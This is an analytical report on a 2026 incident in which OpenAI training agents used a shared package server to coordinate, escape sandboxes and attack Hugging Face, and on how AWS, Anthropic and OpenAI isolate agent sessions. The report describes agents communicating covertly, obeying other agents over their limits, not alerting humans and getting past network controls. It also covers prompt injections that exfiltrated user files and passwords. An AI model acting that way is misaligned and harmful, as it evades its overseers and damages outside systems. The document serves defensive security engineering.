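Information from earlier runs could reach later ones through the text on the board or through changes to the model's weights. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a talk in which OpenAI described the first route. The company began training a new, highly persistent model on 11 June. It could use Artifactory and read messages left by agents from earlier runs. Agents using this model later made up about 95 percent of those in the Hugging Face attack, and most of the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

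To study the second route, OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from a training run that contributed to the persistent model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the model first learned to cooperate in exercises with the official collaboration tool, where working with other agents helps, and then tried to cooperate where it had no such tool. When this helped an agent get a reward, training made the behaviour more likely in later runs.

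The rebuild on 6 July deleted the messages but left the weights unchanged, so agents could start again with an empty board and the same tendency to look for one. Their reasoning suggests that they had no memory of the earlier board. Several expressed surprise at finding other agents, and the founder of the main July board took about seven hours to go from discovering that it could write to Artifactory to asking for help. Training probably carried over a general habit of seeking help through shared systems rather than knowledge of a particular place to look.

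OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The company reviewed the run afterwards, using monitors it had improved to detect the behaviour it was looking for, and it did not train a second model without the collaboration exercises for comparison. It reports that such improvised channels were rare in training. GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined the board too, so the behaviour was not limited to the persistent model. Wijk and colleagues add that agents from other companies have set up improvised message boards.

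On 19 July, agents using a third internal model found secret keys and code that agents in earlier runs had left in a part of Artifactory readable by anyone in the environment. They used the keys and code to regain administrator rights without repeating the original break-in.

### An infrastructure failure, a model failure or both

Several security writers see the case as an ordinary failure to isolate a shared service. Horatau points out that browser developers have long assumed that attackers will eventually escape a sandbox, and so have added further barriers. OpenAI put agents with strong hacking skills beside a service that they could all write to and that had internet access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says the whole escalation ran through one piece of shared infrastructure with broader access than it needed. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls the case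 a systems problem more than an alignment problem, and objects to a popular account that described the agents as civilisations that rose and fell.

This reading explains the first message board well. The agents did not have to bypass anything to create it, and any program with the same access could have used it. The reading also explains why the board lasted so long, since staff saw signs of it twice before July and did not stop it.

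It is less convincing as an explanation of what the agents did with the board. A package repository with a common login is fairly ordinary, but ordinary programs don't use one to ask strangers for help. OpenAI identifies four patterns in the models' behaviour: seeking rewards by unintended means, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation and adopting goals from other agents.

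The last pattern matters most for isolation, because a message from another session can work like a prompt injection. In one case, an agent wrote that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a message telling it to go ahead and setting a six-minute deadline, and the first agent complied. Messages could also restrain agents, as when one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access but dropped the idea after another objected.

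The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it anyway. The estimate excludes agents that found the board and soon left. OpenAI describes some agents that declined to take part because they considered the activity wrong. The investigators searched all their transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

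OpenAI's evidence on safeguards also suggests that the models' behaviour mattered. OpenAI ran the July tests without the system prompt, harness and automatic reviewers it uses in its products, partly to measure the models' full abilities. It later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the production harness and system prompt could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. In a separate check of records from the incident, OpenAI found that the automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

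These results are preliminary, and they measure attacks on infrastructure, not messages between agents. The same safeguards might be less effective against notes asking for a missing file, which look much less dangerous than attempts to gain administrator rights. The results also show what the company's products would probably do in a similar test, not what customers' agents do when they have access to a writable repository for weeks.

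Each reading explains part of the case. If each run had used its own repository, no other agent would have read an agent's request for a file, however strongly the model was inclined to cooperate. The shared repository would still have been a weakness, though an unused one, if the models had stopped at the limits of their tasks. Separate repositories are the more dependable fix for session isolation, because a boundary between sessions should hold even when the program inside misbehaves.

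Scale is another reason not to rely on behaviour alone. Suppose 5 percent of 20,000 agents, or 1,000, would attack shared infrastructure without safeguards. A hundredfold reduction would still leave 10. Other agents would be less likely to join them than in July, but the 10 could still share what they found if they could all write to the same repository.

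## Designs that separate machines, credentials and network paths for each session

OpenAI gave every run its own container, but the runs could all write to one package server, many of them under the same login. An operator that wants to keep sessions apart therefore has to examine every service the sandboxes can reach, as well as the sandboxes themselves. The same questions apply to each service:

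- Can a session write to it, or affect it in any other way?
- Can another session observe the result?
- Whose authority does the service use when it carries out a request?

A service can carry messages between sessions only if one session can affect it and another can observe the effect. The service's authority determines how much harm a mistaken or malicious request can do. In June 2026, sessions could affect OpenAI's Artifactory server, other sessions could observe the effects, and the server had too much authority.

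AWS, Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a design for a whole system. AWS rents its system to companies that run their own agents, Anthropic's protects the users of its products, and OpenAI's holds models during training and testing.

### A microVM for each session at AWS

AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* documents Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, a service that runs customers' agents. When an application sends a request with a new session identifier, AgentCore starts a microVM with its own processor allocation, memory and files. Later requests with the same identifier go to the same machine, so the agent can continue where it stopped.

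By default, the machine stops after 15 minutes without activity, or after eight hours even if it is active. AWS then destroys it and clears its memory, which removes any conversation history, preferences and intermediate results the agent stored there. The session identifier remains valid, and the next request that carries it starts a new machine. One session can therefore last for weeks and use many machines.

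A customer can choose to keep some data. Session storage is a folder that carries over to the session's next machine when the current one stops. AgentCore Memory is a separate service that keeps conversation history and learned preferences after the session ends. A planted instruction can survive in either, so erasing the machine may not remove it.

AgentCore leaves it to the customer's application to check which user a session belongs to. Suppose the company that runs agents for the accounting firm and the clinic mistakenly attaches the accountant's session identifier to the receptionist's message. AgentCore would deliver the message to the accountant's microVM, where the agent has the firm's invoices. This is the same look-up error that mixes message histories, but here it also exposes files and running programs to the wrong user. AWS requires identifiers of at least 33 characters, which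 makes them hard to guess but doesn't stop the application from attaching the wrong one.

The agent and any shell commands the application sends to the session run in the same environment. The microVM prevents other sessions from reading a password stored there, but this gives little protection if the customer puts the same database password in every microVM.

### Three boundaries at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, explains why three of the company's products use different sandboxes. On claude.ai, the chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers in a gVisor container, with a new set of files for each session. The container is meant to protect tenants from one another and Anthropic's systems from all of them, since the users' own computers are not at risk.

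Claude Code works on a developer's own computer. At first it asked for permission before each file change, command or network connection. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic found that the more requests they saw, the less attention they paid. The company then added a sandbox that uses the operating system's restrictions. The agent can read files, but it can write only in the project folder and has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84 percent. The sandbox protects the computer from the agent, but it doesn't separate two sessions that work in the same folder.

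Claude Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine because it is for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a command is safe. The machine can access only a workspace folder the user selects and a folder of Claude settings. The user's passwords stay on the host, and the virtual machine gets a token with limited rights for that session only. The user can also make a folder read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

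Anthropic later moved parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. The loop that calls the model originally ran inside it, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working entirely. With the loop on the host, Claude can still reply and help find the fault. Local MCP servers also moved to the host, partly because some need databases or other programs there. Anthropic treats these servers like any other software the user has chosen to install. Two sessions that call the same local server can affect each other through it, even if each runs its code in its own virtual machine.

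The workspace and the settings folder also remain after the session ends. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved there loads every time the agent starts.

According to Anthropic, the hypervisors, gVisor and system-call filters have been dependable, and the failures came from software the company wrote itself. This evidence is useful because Anthropic describes its failures in detail, but it covers only the flaws that somebody found and reported.

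### OpenAI's research environment after July 2026

OpenAI made its first changes on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It required every workload in the affected environment to run in a microVM, initially blocked all outgoing connections, and cut off access to Artifactory before removing it. The longer-term design assumes that agents will sometimes take over a machine or a service, so it uses several independent barriers.

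High-risk or untrusted code must run in a virtual machine. Separate network controls operate at the sandbox and at the cluster of machines that hosts the sandboxes. An agent that takes over its own virtual machine would still be subject to the controls outside it.

On 9 July, an agent that had gained control of the virtual machine around its container tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it. The agent then reached the internet through Artifactory, which was allowed to connect. A second layer of network control would not have helped if it had made the same exception. OpenAI therefore also plans to isolate, restrict or replace every supporting service that the sandboxes can still reach.

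OpenAI lists all of this under "changes made", but its wording shows that some parts were unfinished when it published the report.

| Part of the design | Reported status |
|---|---|
| Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | Required |
| Two independent layers of network control for that code | In place |
| No direct or relayed internet access for high-risk workloads, apart from a cached service | In force |
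| Approved destinations only, across all research clusters | Under way |
| Supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced | Under way |
| Regular security tests by OpenAI's own models | In development |
| A way to stop all tests of one kind quickly | In development |

The work on supporting services matters most for keeping sessions apart, because the agents' messages went through such a service. OpenAI doesn't disclose what replaced Artifactory, whether each run has its own copy, or which login the runs use. It also gives few details about the cached internet service. In May, agents used an earlier form of that service to create repositories on Hugging Face, so calling a service a cache doesn't mean that sessions can only read from it.

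### One test for every shared service

The table applies the questions from the start of this section to services outside the sandbox. "Not disclosed" means that the company's account of the design doesn't cover the point, so the boundary may still exist.

| Shared service | Can a session write to it? | Can another session observe the result? | Whose authority does it use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCore session storage | Yes | Not disclosed, but the same session's next machine can | Not disclosed |
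| AgentCore Memory | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| claude.ai connectors to outside services | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Claude Code project folder | Yes | Yes, in the same folder | The user's |
| Cowork workspace | Yes, unless it is read-only | Yes, if both sessions use the folder | The user's |
| Anthropic's API, as used by Cowork | Yes | Not disclosed | A token for the session |
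| Local tool servers used by Cowork | Depends on the tool | Depends on the tool | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI's Artifactory in June 2026 | Yes | Yes | A login common to many runs |
| OpenAI's current package service | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI's cached internet service | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

All three companies explain their machine boundaries in much more detail than their shared services. None of the three accounts covers prompt caches or batches on the model server.

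A customer can fill in some of the gaps by experiment. One session writes a long random marker to each service it can reach, and a second session, under another tenant's login, looks for it. Finding the marker shows that the service connects the two sessions, but not finding it is weaker evidence that they are separate, because the second session may have looked in the wrong place.

### Why a network allowlist does not isolate sessions

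A network allowlist names the destinations that a sandbox may contact. If *D* is the set of approved destinations, the rule for a request *r* is

allow *r* if destination(*r*) is in *D*.

The rule applies regardless of what the request does or whose account it uses. Suppose the firm's sandbox and the clinic's sandbox are both allowed to contact the same document service. If the accountant's agent saves a file there and the receptionist's agent can open it, data has passed from one tenant to the other, even though the sandboxes never contacted each other and both connections went to an approved destination. If 1,000 sessions can use such a service this way, any of the 499,500 pairs of sessions can exchange data through it.

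Read-only internet access may not be enough to isolate sessions from each other. Import AI (2026) reports that researchers found about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to only read the web, but they found a way to write through their read access. They used the wiki mainly to ask each other for answers. Any site that displays a record of its visitors' requests could serve the same purpose.

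Anthropic learned about a different weakness of allowlists from an outside report on Cowork. The virtual machine needed access to Anthropic's API, which also accepts file uploads. A malicious file in the workspace contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it checked only the destination, which was approved.

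Anthropic concluded that approving a destination grants access to every function available there. It fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes a request to the API only if the request carries that machine's own session token. The servers could not have made this check alone, because requests from Cowork look the same as requests from any other customer's program.

An approved service may also fail to check authority at all. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, cites a personal agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation because the booking system let any user cancel anyone's place. In most of the cases the group collected, the agent used network access that somebody had given it, on purpose or by mistake, rather than escaping a sandbox.

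Approved servers can also pass data on. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported in October that researchers had found a flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox.

A better rule would cover the operation and the account as well as the destination. For session *s*, with a set of permissions *P*(*s*),

allow *r* if (destination(*r*), operation(*r*), account(*r*)) is in *P*(*s*).

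For a package server, *P*(*s*) might allow a session to download approved packages under its own login, but not to create folders or list what others have fetched. Somebody has to write these permissions for each service, and the proxy has to parse each service's requests well enough to apply them. This is more work than keeping a list of addresses, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a custom proxy can be the weakest part of the design.

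### The debate over whether sandboxing is enough

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* in September 2026, mainly to assess other people's arguments about the OpenAI case and several later incidents.

One view is that the sandboxes failed because they were poor. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who thought that even an open-weight model from 2025 could have made this kind of escape with the right software around it. He thought the case was surprising only to people who had assumed that OpenAI's sandboxes were sound. Green's account of the response partly supports this view, because OpenAI's staff left a weeks-old flaw in the server's Linux kernel unpatched when they rebuilt it in July.

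Other incidents fit the same explanation. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs and found six in which Claude had attacked real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a partner company, it did, so it could reach those systems without breaking out of a sandbox. On this view, it is too early to conclude that sandboxes cannot hold agents until companies have tried closing them properly.

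Supporters of strong sandboxes can also point out that the alternatives are less reliable. In a test at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt containing an instruction to send the employee's cloud passwords to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so it didn't look suspicious. A sandbox that hid the password file or blocked the connection would have stopped every attempt.

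The opposing view is that many useful agents have to communicate, and a sandbox can't block a channel that the job requires. Green's example is the instructions that OpenAI's agents left for each other. The same could happen between different people's personal assistants if they read email, Slack messages and shared documents. Green argues that this creates the conditions for a worm, a harmful program that spreads by itself from one machine to the next. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on self-copying prompt injections, although Green knew of no such attack outside a test.

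Stronger machines would not solve that problem, and some evidence suggests that ordinary virtual machines are too weak as well. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a finding from the security company Trail of Bits that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a model with strong hacking skills, in this case GPT-5.6-Cyber. Even seemingly harmless features, such as a virtual display, gave the model more to attack. The result may not apply to microVMs, which leave out most such features, but it weakens the case for relying on a single barrier. Network controls can have gaps too. OpenAI paused training of a new internal model in late September, two months after beginning its redesign, because an agent had used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot.

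Agents also look for such gaps without an attacker's encouragement. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help with the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they misbehaved there much less often than earlier models. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, cut how often models reached outside by up to 96 percent. A reduction that large would lower a rate of 25 percent to 1 percent. The test was designed to tempt the models, so the rates in normal use should be lower, but they are unlikely to be zero.

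Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, accept part of each argument. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they consider securing agents an unsolved problem that will need more investment as models improve. They expect additional spending on control to achieve more than additional spending on alignment (training models to behave as intended).

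The two sides disagree more about agents in general than about session isolation. The accounting firm's agent and the clinic's agent have no reason to exchange anything, so their operator can give them separate machines, credentials and services, and treat any remaining connection as a fault. Ptacek's criticism is persuasive here. But if the firm's agent emails the clinic an invoice, the clinic's agent has to read text the other agent wrote. The operator can then only limit what the clinic's agent may do after reading it, for instance by requiring a person to approve payments. Green's argument applies to this kind of contact, which better virtual machines do not make safe.

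### What separation costs

Separate package stores repeat work, just as separate prompt caches do. If 1,000 sessions each need the same 500 MB of software, a shared store would download it from the internet once, but separate stores would download 500 GB in total.

An operator can keep most of this saving by filling a shared store in advance and giving sessions read-only access to it. But an agent may need a package that the store lacks. OpenAI's agents left their first notes in May because files were missing, so a stricter store could make agents more likely to look for other ways to get packages. Agents should therefore have an approved way to request a package or report that a task is impossible. O’Rahilly and Kaviani tested a related measure, a tool that lets the model report weaknesses in its sandbox.

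Separate machines also take time to start. Suppose an accountant sends an agent on AgentCore a request every 20 minutes during an eight-hour day, and each request takes a minute. With the default idle limit of 15 minutes, the machine stops before each new request, so the accountant waits for 24 starts. If the company raises the limit to 30 minutes, one machine can serve the whole day, but it works for only 24 minutes and holds its memory while idle for the rest.

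A strong boundary can hide an agent from the people who are supposed to monitor it. Companies that tried Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. An operator with thousands of separate sandboxes has to collect logs from every sandbox and store them where no session can read or change them.

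The last drawback is that isolated agents can't help each other. OpenAI doesn't regard communication between agents as a problem in itself, since dividing up a task lets them work faster. Jing and colleagues warn that collaboration without isolation can amplify a failure, because one agent's bad message can spread to the rest.

Operators can isolate agents from one another and still give them a shared place to work. In an experiment on finding software flaws, Anthropic gave each of 45 agents its own virtual machine and provided one forum where they could all coordinate and review each other's work. Such a forum can record who wrote each message, admit only the agents on one project and let staff read everything. OpenAI had arranged none of these controls for its package server. The accounting firm could set up a similar forum for agents working on the same audit and keep the clinic's agents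 out.
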